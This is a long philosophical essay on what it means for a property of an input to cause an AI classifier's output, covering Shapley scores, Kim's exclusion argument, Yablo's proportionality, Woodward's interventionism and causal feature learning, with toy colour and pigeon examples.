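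The explanation also depends on which situations are considered. If they include only squares, red alone explains the "yes" in the "both" model, because every red square gets a "yes". Chockler and Halpern point out that brain tumours are so rare that, among scans from the general population, a single pixel could count as an almost perfect explanation of the answer "no tumour". They recommend considering only patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the explanation to hold with very high probability.

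In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Only Suzy's throw is an actual cause. The "either" model could work similarly, checking the colour first and the shape only if it doesn't find red. Given a red square, it would answer "yes" without checking the shape. If the variables include the results of the two checks, the colour alone is the actual cause, because changing the colour while holding the shape check at its actual result (it found nothing) changes the answer to "no". A model that checks both properties at once would give the same answers to every image, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two models apart.

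Not everyone agrees that overdetermining causes act only as a pair. Andreas and Guenther (2022) propose a test that starts with a causal model leaving open whether the effect occurs. A candidate can be a cause only if adding it makes the effect follow. With colour and shape left open in the "either" model, adding "red" leads to a "yes", so red passes the test by itself. The disagreement is about what to call a cause, since both sides would accept the same list of the model's answers.

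### Shapley scores for properties

It would be simpler to give each property a score, but recall that SHAP splits the credit equally between red and square in the "both" model and in the "either" model alike. The formula shows what gets lost. Let v stand for the model's output when only the listed properties are present, with a blue circle as the baseline. Red's score has one term for each order of adding the properties:

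score(red) = ½ [v(red) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(red, square) − v(square)]

For the "both" model this is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. For the "either" model it is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. Square's scores are the same by symmetry. A third model, which outputs ½ for one property and 1 for both, also has these scores:

| Model | Neither | Red only | Square only | Red and square | Red's score | Square's score |
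|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Half for each | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Someone who sees two scores of ½ will probably assume that each property adds half, which is true only of the third model.

The interaction between the two properties distinguishes the three models. It is defined as v(red, square) − v(red) − v(square) + v(neither), which equals 1 for the "both" model, −1 for the "either" model and 0 for the third. A positive interaction means that the properties' combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that it is smaller.

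### The exclusion problem

All of this assumes that an image's colour can affect a model's output. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which is about the mind, casts doubt on that. Being in pain depends on some physical property of the brain, and that property is already enough to produce the behaviour we attribute to pain. Unless behaviour routinely has two complete causes, the pain itself does not seem to cause it. The Encyclopedia notes that the argument threatens any property that different physical arrangements can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. Redness in an image is such a property, because many different grids of numbers contain a red square, and each grid is enough by itself to fix the model's output. If Kim is right, it may never be strictly true that a model answered "yes" because the square was red.

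Raymont replies that relevant properties don't compete in this way. An event has its effects partly because of when and where it happens, but nobody thinks of times and places as extra causes. More than one property can explain why a single cause had its effect. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, question the principle behind the argument, which is that a higher-level property cannot cause something if the physical property it depends on is already sufficient. They argue that if causes are difference-makers, the principle holds in some cases but not in others. Stephen Yablo's answer depends on how specific the cause needs to be.

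Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit accept that lower-level properties produce an effect, but argue that higher-level ones can still explain it. They compare a higher-level property to a computer program, which ensures that something happens without moving any electrons. Pettit defines the idea more exactly in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual lower-level realizer produces the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. If we treat the whole grid of pixel values as the realizer, redness programs for "yes" in a model that responds only to red, because any grid with a red shape in it would get a "yes". A list of one image's pixel values doesn't show that other grids with a red shape would get the same answer.

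Programming for an effect is not enough to identify the model's rule, because redness programs for "yes" both in the model that responds only to red and in the "either" model. Pettit compares programming with difference-making, which also requires the absence of the property to program for the absence of the effect. Redness meets this condition in the model that responds only to red, but not in the "either" model, where a blue square still gets a "yes". The difference-maker in the "either" model is the odd property of being red or square. Pettit prefers programming as the simpler answer to Kim, but an auditor who wants to know what would change the output needs to find the difference-maker.

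### Models as mathematical objects

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) objects more generally that, strictly speaking, nothing in a model causes anything. On this view, a red square does not cause the output 1, just as 2 + 2 does not cause 4. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and explaining the model means explaining that function. A model is also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification that many computers can carry out.

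Erasmus and colleagues take the opposite view, using the example of a network that reads mammograms. They count feeding in the image as a causal process and the signals between the network's layers as causal interactions. Buijsman accepts that a computer goes through causal steps when it runs a model, but he distinguishes the run from the model because a bug or hardware fault can make a particular run go wrong.

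Buijsman still thinks that changing inputs can explain outputs. James Woodward's definition of an intervention has four conditions, and Buijsman argues that a change of input can meet all of them if the word "cause" is removed. One condition is that the change must affect the output only through the variable that was changed. A change to the input meets this condition because it can reach the output only through the model's function. This holds for the input as a whole, but not necessarily for a property such as colour. Painting a red square blue can also make it darker, and the model may be responding to the brightness.

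Buijsman doesn't appeal to causes, so he needs another way to explain why inputs explain outputs and not the other way round. Mathematical dependence can run in both directions. Software can find the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, so it can be true that if the answer had been "no", the square would have been blue. Some philosophers reply that there is no definite truth about which input it would have been, because many different inputs could have produced the "no". Buijsman follows Marc Lange in rejecting this reply, because there can be a definite answer once the situation is described in enough detail. He instead appeals to the order of the computer's steps. The computer has to read the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output would leave the input unchanged.

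This answer is sensible, but it brings back much of the causation that Buijsman wanted to remove. If the direction of explanation comes from what happens when a computer runs the model, the explanation relies on a causal process. A decision about a particular patient is also the output of a particular run, and someone who edits the patient's scan and runs the model again is intervening on a physical system. Both views lead to the same tests and results when the computer works properly, but they differ when something fails. If a fault in a hospital's computer erases the colour from a photograph of a mole before the calculation starts, the model's function may still depend on colour, but the mole's colour did not cause that patient's result.

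## How specific should the named property be?

If tests show that a model answered "yes" to a scarlet square because of its colour, an explanation still has to specify whether the colour mattered because it was scarlet, red or just bright. In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither more specific nor more general than the effect requires.

### Sophie and the scarlet target

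In Yablo's example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at red things of any shade and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Naming scarlet as the cause seems wrong, or at least worse than naming red, because she would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes the idea exact with the notion of screening off. A candidate cause x screens off another candidate y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x been present without y. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, gives the definitions that Yablo builds on this:

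- A cause is enough for an effect if it screens off all its determinates, the more specific versions of it.
- A cause is required for an effect if none of its determinables, the more general versions of it, screens it off.
- A cause is proportional to an effect if it is both enough and required.

Scarlet is enough for Sophie's peck, because a slightly different scarlet would also have made her peck. But it isn't required. If the target had been red without being scarlet, she would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. Red is enough, because she pecks at every shade of it. It is also required. If the target had been brightly coloured without being red, such as bright green, she wouldn't have pecked. For the same reason, being brightly coloured is not enough. It is required, though, because she wouldn't have pecked at a dull grey target either. (The example treats every red as a bright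 colour.)

| Property of the target | Enough? | Required? | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | yes | no | no |
| Red | yes | yes | yes |
| Brightly coloured | no | yes | no |

*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell, 2017) adds a second pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. For Alice, scarlet is proportional and red is too general. Both pigeons peck at a scarlet target, so nobody could tell from that peck alone whether red or scarlet is the right description.

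Proportionality only compares more and less specific versions of the same feature. Being square is not a version of being red, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Yablo shows that superproportionality, a stronger test that would compare unrelated features, can eliminate every candidate. It requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and not be screened off by any of them. If each condition has an even chance of being met for a given rival, a candidate has a 1/4 chance of surviving that comparison. With n candidates, the chance that all of them are eliminated is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. An investigator therefore has to find out by other means whether the colour or the shape mattered, and can then use proportionality to decide how specifically to describe it.

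### False, less explanatory or misleading

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with naming scarlet as the cause. The statement could be false, true but a poor explanation, or true but misleading.

List and Menzies hold that a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation where the property is present, and in none where it is absent. In their example, a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. On their account, the cause was "a dose of at least 150 mg". "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked, and "a dose above 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have failed.

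Many philosophers also attribute this strict view to Yablo. Rubenstein thinks they are mistaken, because Yablo wrote in 1992 that proportionality is not necessary for causation, and that people should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates. But Yablo's wording varies, and in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* the principle begins "c causes e only if".

James Woodward and Brad Weslake hold that scarlet did cause the peck but that red explains it better. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, points out that theories of causation based on interventions require only that some change to the cause would have changed the effect. Replacing scarlet with black would have stopped Sophie pecking, so scarlet was a cause. List and Menzies in effect require that every relevant alternative to scarlet would have stopped her. Weslake still considers red the better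 explanation because it gives more information about how the pecking depends on the colour, applies to more situations, and would have remained true if the target had been a different shade of red.

Thomas Bontly argued in 2005 that the problem with saying "scarlet caused the peck" is conversational. He appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Someone who specifies "scarlet" therefore suggests that the shade mattered. Rubenstein reports an objection from Cei Maslen, who doubts that the more specific statement is more informative. If causes are sufficient for their effects, "red caused the peck" implies that any red would have worked, which "scarlet caused the peck" does not. Weslake combines the two approaches, arguing that speakers avoid naming scarlet, even though the statement would be true, because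 they are under pressure to give the best explanation available.

### Woodward's version

Woodward defines proportionality for variables, each with at least two possible values. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) quotes his 2010 definition, under which the link between a cause variable and an effect variable should convey accurate information about when the effect takes each of its values, and nothing else.

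Rubenstein divides this into three requirements. A variable is exhaustive if its values cover all the relevant situations. It is accurate if its stated link with the effect holds in the situations it covers. It is parsimonious if different values always go with different effects. Applied to Sophie, only red/not red meets all three:

| Values of the colour variable | Exhaustive? | Accurate? | Parsimonious? |
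|---|---|---|---|
| Red / not red | yes | yes | yes |
| Scarlet / cyan | no | yes | yes |
| Scarlet / not scarlet | yes | no | yes |
| Every exact shade | yes | yes | no |

Woodward later dropped parsimony. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he describes two ways a causal claim can go wrong. It can assert a dependence that doesn't exist, which he calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which he calls omission. "She pecked because the target was coloured" is false because she doesn't peck at every colour, while "She pecked because it was scarlet" omits her response to other reds. A claim with omissions can still be true, and omission is a matter of degree, so one true claim can be more proportional than another.

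Without a parsimony requirement, a list of how Sophie the pigeon responds to every exact shade is as good an explanation as "she pecks at red". Rubenstein objects that this seems to remove any preference for general causes. Woodward accepts that his version permits general descriptions without requiring them. He adds that the most detailed explanations, in terms of fundamental physics, are never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact physical state of a pigeon.

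That reply is much weaker for an AI model, because anyone with full access can inspect the input's pixel values and the model's weights. The reason to prefer "it responded to red" must then be that people can understand this explanation and use it to predict the model's other answers.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* on The Brains Blog, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo argue that people simplify causal information even when this loses some of it, which conflicts with Woodward's advice against omission. For example, if a model's score for "cat" rises steadily as fur gets darker, the explanation "dark fur" is short and easy to use, but it leaves out the difference between dark grey and black.

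### Scarlet or cyan

Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's 2010 definition cannot favour the variable red/not red over scarlet/cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so every change between those two values changes the effect, just as with red/not red. Anyone can construct such a variable for any effect that depends on something, by pairing the exact value that occurred with another exact value that would have prevented the effect.

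One reply, given in McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, is to require variables to be exhaustive. Whether a variable is exhaustive depends on which possibilities are under consideration. If Sophie's targets come from a paint factory that makes only scarlet and cyan, the variable scarlet/cyan covers every possibility and is acceptable. If the targets can be any colour, it omits most of the possibilities.

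Another reply compares what the two causal statements imply. Let do(x) mean that someone sets the target to the exact colour x, and let Y be whether Sophie pecks. A value such as "red" has a determinate effect if every exact colour that counts as red gives Y the same probabilities:

p(Y | do(x₁)) = p(Y | do(x₂)) for all reds x₁ and x₂

Suppose "whether the target is red causes pecking" means that red and not red each have a determinate effect, and that the two effects differ. In Sophie's case, every shade of red produces a peck and no other colour does. It follows that scarlet produces a peck and cyan doesn't, and likewise for any other pair of a red and a non-red colour. The reverse doesn't follow, because the statement about scarlet and cyan is also true of Alice. The statement about red is therefore more informative.

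This is a reason to prefer general causes, but they can't be so general that their effects are no longer determinate. The best variable divides the colours into the fewest groups such that all the colours in a group have the same effect. The variable scarlet/not scarlet fails because "not scarlet" includes both crimson and cyan, which have different effects on Sophie. Causal feature learning, a machine learning method, looks in data for groups whose members all have the same effect.

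The argument depends on what "causes" means. The weaker definition, which Woodward uses for causation in general, requires only that some change in the target's colour would change the pecking. If one red and one other colour have different effects, it doesn't follow that scarlet and cyan do, so the implication fails. But people who hear that a model responds to red will probably expect it to treat all reds alike, and the stronger definition matches that expectation. Testing the model on one scarlet image and one cyan image isn't enough to justify that expectation.

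### Red, or food, or tickling

Franklin-Hall's second objection is that preferring exhaustive variables makes causes far too general. Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The cause "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" then covers more possibilities than "a red target" and predicts her pecking just as accurately. The standard that favours red over scarlet therefore also favours this disjunction over red. The argument about informativeness favours the disjunction too, because if nobody is feeding, tickling or stimulating Sophie, the statement about the disjunction implies the statement about red and adds to it.

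Scientists explain an event by naming a specific cause, not by listing everything that could have produced it. An ecologist may explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes the year before. The more exhaustive cause would be "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake", which gives little information about what happened to the rabbits.

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could set a limit. A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Red makes Sophie peck only if there is enough light, while food may work only if the air carries its smell. The disjunction "red or food" needs both conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But one can write the conditions for every route to a peck into the cause, starting with "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". The resulting cause is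 perfectly stable and exhaustive, but almost useless as an explanation.

A more direct limit is naturalness, David Lewis's idea that some properties reflect real divisions in the world while others are arbitrary collections. Yablo suggested in 2003 trading proportionality off against naturalness, which could favor red over the very unnatural "red or food or tickling". Franklin-Hall is wary of this solution because, if philosophers learn which properties are natural from the explanations scientists give, naturalness can't do much to justify those explanations.

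*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (Rubenstein, 2024) describes a case where naturalness gives the wrong result. A pigeon pecks at red objects and yellow ones. Scientists then discover that all red or yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, though the pigeon's eyes detect only the frequency of the light. "Red or yellow" now corresponds to something fairly natural, but it still seems the wrong cause to name when the pigeon pecks at a red target.

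Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, instead defends cohesion, which depends on how similar the cases covered by a property are to one another. On this proposal, the relevant similarities can be higher-level than those in fundamental physics, such as closeness in the space of colours. Shades of red are close together in that space, while red targets and chin-tickling have little in common.

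Woodward's solution is to keep separate variables for things that people can change independently and that work through different pathways. Sophie's food and the colour of her target would then be two variables, with no need to combine them into one cause.

Separate variables suit AI models well. The "either" model, which answers "yes" to anything red or square, needs one variable for colour, one for shape and a rule that combines them. This description includes everything the model responds to, without treating "red or square" as a single property. Strictly requiring properties to be natural or cohesive is riskier. A trained network might give the same answer to several colours that aren't close together and that no single word covers. If an explanation could name only cohesive properties, it would have to leave out some of those colours or include others that the network treats differently.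 Rubenstein discusses the milder option of weighing cohesion against proportionality and accepting a disjunctive cause when nothing better is available.

### Hemlock and other ordinary causes

Socrates drank hemlock and died, but another poison would also have killed him. If causes must be proportional, it seems that the poison killed him and the hemlock did not. McDonnell argues that the strict view makes most ordinary causal claims false. On that view, a dog's bark didn't wake the baby if any loud noise would have done so, and a rock didn't break the window if a brick would have. Philosophers test theories of causation against judgements like these, so anyone who rejects them all also rejects much of the evidence for their own theory.

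McDonnell's other example is harder to dismiss as loose talk. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have. Philosophers of causation agree that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it fails List and Menzies's test because the window would have broken anyway. "A child's throw" passes, because the window wouldn't have broken if neither child had thrown.

McDonald defends the strict view by pointing out that these examples don't specify the alternatives. People who hear that Socrates drank hemlock assume that he would otherwise have taken no poison at all. On that assumption, drinking hemlock is proportional to his death. She also imagines a jailer who can afford either hemlock leaves or hemlock milk, but not both, and who forces Socrates to consume whichever he buys. She thinks people would then say that consuming hemlock killed him, rather than that drinking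 it did.

Weslake doubts that judgements depend on the alternatives in this way. He considers two versions of the pigeon example. In one, if the target had not been its actual shade, it would have been a different red. In the other, it would not have been red at all. His judgements about the cause are the same in both. McDonald's judgement about the jailer and Weslake's about the pigeon are both intuitions, and neither of them ran an experiment.

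Woodward wrote on The Brains Blog that there was very little systematic research on the question. The one exception he knew of was a series of experiments by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced causal judgements. This supports the idea that people prefer proportional causes, but it is weaker evidence that they consider claims about other causes false.

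Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected to the strict view in 2012 with a mathematical example. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that X = 3 caused Y to be 6, although X = 22 would have had the same result. Woodward agrees, and his version of proportionality does not make such claims false. Weslake gives a similar example of a plant that dies if it gets no water or too much. If it gets none and dies, the lack of water killed it, but on the strict view the cause would have to be "no water or too much water".

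Classifiers can have this kind of response too. A model might label animals with very dark or very pale fur "cat" and those with mid-brown fur "dog". A natural explanation of its answer for a black cat is that the fur was dark. On the strict view, this explanation is false if pale fur is a relevant alternative. McDonald's defence could make it true, but only by restricting the comparison to brown animals. The same explanation can therefore be proportional for one set of photographs and too specific for another.

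### "Because of the dark fur"

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a black cat "cat", and its developer explains that it said "cat" because of the dark fur. Whether that is a good explanation depends on what else the model would have called a cat. The table compares three possible models:

| What the model labels "cat" | Proportionality as a condition on causation | As a mark of better explanation | As a rule of conversation |
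|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal with dark fur | True | True, at the right level of detail | True and appropriate |
| Any animal with fur | False | True, but leaves out pale fur | True, but suggests that darkness mattered |
| Only animals with black fur | False | False, because it implies that dark grey fur would work | True, but not detailed enough |

If the model accepts any fur, the developer's explanation will mislead people whichever view is right, because they will expect the model to fail on white cats. The views disagree about whether the explanation is false, which would matter if a regulation required only that explanations be true. On the second and third views, the dark fur is a cause because replacing it with bare skin would change the answer. "Because of the dark fur" would therefore comply, even though the model ignores how dark the fur is. To prevent such explanations, a regulation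 would also have to require the right level of detail.

Yablo's proportionality test also doesn't rule out every irrelevant property. Rubenstein discusses a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape, but these vary with its value, so the sound would probably have been different if the value had been. The test doesn't rule out the value because value isn't a more specific or more general version of size and shape. Similarly, if every dark-furred animal in a set of test images has yellow eyes, "dark fur and yellow eyes" predicts the model's answers as well as "dark fur" does. To separate the two, someone has to find or make images of dark-furred animals with eyes of another colour.

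An explanation may also have exceptions. Rubenstein mentions that a few of the physically possible ways to present a red target involve a stray particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon, so strictly speaking, a red target doesn't guarantee a peck. An image model might likewise give the wrong answer to a few pictures of dark fur that contain an unusual pattern of noise. On the strict view, one such picture would make "because of the dark fur" false, unless the picture didn't count as relevant. Woodward's graded version is more practical here, because an investigator can report how often the model's answers fit the explanation and describe the exceptions.

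An explanation must also describe the effect at some level of detail. *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* (Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang, 2024) asks how specific that description should be once the cause has been chosen, and argues that existing accounts of proportionality leave this open. For example, a model might label any furry animal "cat" but be more confident the darker the fur. "Because of the dark fur" is then too specific to explain the label, but not specific enough to explain why its confidence was exactly 0.93.

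## Can the causing property be computed from the model's behaviour?

The tests described so far require somebody to think of candidate properties, such as red or square, but a model may respond to something nobody has thought of. Causal feature learning doesn't need a list of candidates. It groups together all the inputs that have the same effect. This shows which differences between inputs matter but not how to describe them, which is a serious limitation for an ordinary classifier.

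*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) developed the method for any behaviour that images trigger, whether in people, animals, neurons or machines. Fang and Zhang's *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* regards Yablo's proportionality as implicit in this way of constructing variables.

### Grouping hues by their effects

Hue is a colour's position on a wheel, measured in degrees. Red is at 0, yellow at 60, green at 120, blue at 240, and the wheel returns to red at 360. Suppose a system responds to a coloured square with "yes" or "no", and its answers are partly random. An experimenter sets the square to each hue many times and records how often the answer is "yes":

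| Hue in degrees | Colours | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 340–360 and 0–20 | Reds | 0.9 |
| 20–70 | Oranges and yellows | 0.5 |
| 70–340 | All others | 0.1 |

Two inputs are equivalent if forcing either one gives the same distribution of the behaviour:

i ~ j if and only if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

Here T is the behaviour, I is the image, and man(I = i) means setting the image to i and changing nothing else. A set of equivalent images is a cell, and the cells together form the causal partition. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause as the variable whose value is an image's cell. In this example it has three values. Hues of 5 and 15 degrees are in the same cell, so the difference between them doesn't matter, but a hue of 25 degrees is in a different cell.

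The members of a cell don't have to look alike. If blue hues from 200 to 220 degrees also gave a probability of 0.9, they would be in the same cell as the reds. Few investigators would think of testing "red, or blue between 200 and 220 degrees", but the method finds this group if the experimenter tries enough hues.

### From observation to experiment

Trying every possible image is usually impossible, and observing which images occur with which behaviour can mislead. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, two hidden coin tosses determine what an image contains. If the first coin lands heads, the image has a vertical bar, and the behaviour also becomes more likely, independently of the image. If the second lands heads, the image has a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely.

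To put illustrative numbers on this, let the behaviour have a basic probability of 0.1. Heads on the first coin adds 0.3, and a horizontal bar in the image adds 0.4:

| Bars in the image | Probability when observed | Probability when someone sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Drawing a vertical bar into an image doesn't affect the coin, so it doesn't change the behaviour. Observation divides the images into four groups, but these groups have only two different effects on the behaviour.

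Under the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, so experiments may merge the groups found by observation but will almost never split them. An experimenter can therefore group images by their observed probabilities, test one image from each group, and merge the groups with the same effect. Here that takes four experiments, however many images there are.

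The theorem assumes that the images and the hidden variables have finitely many possible values, and that the behaviour comes after the image and is not represented in it. The proof covers behaviours with two values, though Chalupka and colleagues say it extends easily to any discrete behaviour.

"Almost always" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of all choices of the underlying probabilities, just as a line has no area. Two images with different effects have the same observed probability only if the underlying probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some choices of probabilities don't satisfy it, so its solutions take up no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together take up no volume either.

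Exceptions are still easy to construct. If heads on the first coin added 0.4 instead of 0.3, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, despite their different effects. Kinney and Watson (2020) point out in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the theorem matters only to someone who accepts this measure of volume as a guide to which probabilities to expect. Near-exceptions also cause problems in practice, because a small sample can't distinguish 0.49 from 0.51.

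An auditor of an AI classifier rarely needs the theorem. If the output depends only on the image, no hidden variable can affect it except through the image, so the observed and experimental probabilities are the same. The theorem is more useful for studying people who work with a model, such as a doctor who reads a scan after meeting the patient.

### Changing an image's effect

Chalupka and colleagues also defined a manipulator function. Given an image and a desired effect, it returns the most similar image that has that effect:

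M(i, k) = the image in cell k that is closest to i

The result depends on the distance measure, which here is the straight-line distance between pixel values. In the hue example, the manipulator would change a yellow square at 60 degrees to 20 degrees, the nearest hue in the 0.9 cell, which is at the edge of the reds rather than a typical red.

To learn the function, they trained a neural network to predict each image's effect. They then searched for small changes to the images that would give the desired prediction, tested the altered images on the real system, added the results to the training data, and repeated.

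Their first experiment used images with horizontal and vertical bars and random noise. After the first round, almost 40% of the alterations failed to change the behaviour as intended, but after 20 rounds only about 6% failed. The manipulator had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones, although both were correlated with the behaviour in the observed data. This shows that the method can separate a cause from a correlate when the cause is simple and the researchers built it in.

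The second experiment used handwritten digits and human judgements. Ten networks, one for each digit, each altered 1,000 images as little as possible to change the digit, for example from 9 to 0. Five people labelled each result, and the majority answers went back into the training data. Over successive rounds, more alterations succeeded, but they became larger, because changing which digit people read requires changing whole strokes.

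Alterations to an image often changed the early networks' answers without changing what people read. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration that makes a network give the wrong answer. Chalupka and colleagues suggested that their procedure could be seen as training a classifier to resist such images.

In both experiments, the researchers could already describe the cells in words. For the digits, they also assumed that people either always or never see a given digit in a given image. On that assumption, the visual cause of answering "yes, this is a 7" is whether people call the image a 7.

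### Why the answer can be trivial

The same thing happens with any deterministic classifier. If a model always gives the same label to the same image, the probability of "cat" is either 1 or 0 for each image. Two images are equivalent exactly when this probability is the same for both, so one cell contains every image labelled "cat" and the other contains everything else. The coarsest property that causes the answer "cat" is therefore being an image that the model labels "cat".

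The property predicts the label perfectly by definition, but it doesn't explain the label. Citing it is like Molière's medical student saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Training a network to predict which cell an image belongs to wouldn't help, because the classifier already does this perfectly.

Grouping inputs by score instead of label gives smaller cells. Suppose a model's score for a hue of h degrees is (1 + cos h)/2. The score is 1 for pure red, 0.5 at 90 and 270 degrees, and 0 for cyan, the opposite of red. Yellow at 60 degrees and magenta at 300 both score 0.75, so they form a cell. "Hues that score 0.75" and "hues 60 degrees from pure red" both describe this cell, but the first description is trivial and the second is informative.

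A real image classifier may give nearly every photograph a different score, so nearly every image could be in its own cell. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, acknowledge that the variables they construct may be "barely coarser (if at all)" than the raw measurements. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) avoids this by assuming a finite number of groups. In practice, someone has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal.

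The 2016 paper also proves that the causal partition is the coarsest description that keeps all the information about causal effects. The calculation should therefore give the trivial answer, which is what remains after removing every distinction that makes no difference to the label.

Recording more than one effect can reveal more structure. In a simulation with 100 neurons, a horizontal bar triggered a pulse of activity with a probability of 0.8, and a vertical bar triggered a rhythm with the same probability. The method used 10,000 images and the simulated responses to recover four groups of images: those with no bar, only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, or both. A further step separates the cause of the pulse from the cause of the rhythm, but Chalupka and colleagues report that almost no possible system has such simpler causes. Even in this simulation, someone has to look at the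 images in a group and notice that they all contain a bar.

The trivial property fails one of LePore and Loewer's conditions for causal relevance, that the link between two properties must not be a matter of logic. An image that makes the model say "cat" gets the answer "cat" by definition. But causal feature learning works with sets of images, so it cannot distinguish two properties shared by exactly the same images. For a model that responds only to red, "red" and "gets a 'yes' from this model" describe the same set, though people can check whether a new image is red without running the model.

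### Ruling out trivial properties

Given this difference, one remedy is to accept only properties that someone can specify without mentioning the model. This rule allows "red" but excludes "gets a 'yes' from this model". However, someone could copy out the model's arithmetic and define the property as "being an image for which this calculation gives more than 0.5", which is just as trivial but doesn't mention the model. A list of every image in the cell would also satisfy the rule. The rule must therefore limit how long or complicated a description can be, and a suitable limit depends on who will use the explanation.

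The objections that Franklin-Hall raised to proportionality also come from a lack of limits on variables, and Woodward defends several criteria for choosing them.

Another option, which Yablo suggests, is to trade generality off against naturalness. For the system that also responds to a band of blue, "red" is the more natural description, but it covers only 40 of the 60 degrees in the cell and leaves out the response to blue, which is the strangest part of the system's behaviour.

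Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, make a similar trade-off mathematically precise. For an input X and a behaviour Y, their method looks for a summary Z of the input that minimises:

I(X; Z) − β × I_c(Y | do(Z))

The first term measures how much information the summary keeps about the input. The second measures how much the uncertainty about the behaviour falls when we set the summary. A larger β keeps more causal detail but makes the summary more complex. In the original hue example, a small enough β would merge hues with different probabilities of "yes".

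But a compressed summary may not be a natural one. If all hues are equally common, a variable recording whether a hue falls in the 40 degrees of red carries about 0.50 bits of information. A variable recording whether it falls in any of 40 one-degree slivers scattered around the colour wheel carries exactly the same amount. For a deterministic yes/no model, the variable "gets a 'yes'" fully controls the answer and carries no unnecessary information, so the formula gives no reason to reject it. Preferring red to scattered slivers requires a separate measure of how similar colours are or how easily people can describe them.

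### Grouping inputs by their usefulness

Kinney and Watson propose choosing the partition according to what a decision maker wants. They object that the original method, causal feature learning, can be both too fine and too coarse. In their invented example, the probability of dying before 50 is 0.026 for people who smoke Marlboro, 0.024 for those who smoke other brands, and 0.001 for non-smokers. Because the first two figures differ slightly, the method treats the brands as different causes. It also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because within each smoking group the two outcomes are equally likely.

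Kinney and Watson's alternative gives each combination of a cause and an outcome a utility, a number for how much the decision maker values it. The expected utility of a choice is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Two causes belong in the same group if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does. With their figures, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, against about 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands, so the two kinds of smoking form one group. Kinney and Watson keep early and late deaths in separate groups because the decision maker values them differently.

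This definition never produces more than two groups of causes, the best one and all the others. If drinking hemlock were a fourth option, it would be in the same group as smoking. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know the best choice, but it is a poor explanation of why people die.

Kinney and Watson also tested their approach on 13,140 weeks of wind and temperature data from the Pacific. The original method had found four wind patterns, including those linked with El Niño, the warming phase, and La Niña, the cooling phase. With a utility function that strongly favoured sea temperatures near 26°C, the new method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that contribute to El Niño.

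Kinney and Watson discuss the objection that their algorithm only repeats the user's interests instead of discovering anything, and reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. This is a good defence of ignoring small differences. A hospital that refers every patient with a score above 0.8 has no practical reason to distinguish 0.83 from 0.99. But utilities don't rule out the trivial property of being an input that gets a "yes". If a user values "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0, the best inputs to a deterministic model are exactly those with that property.

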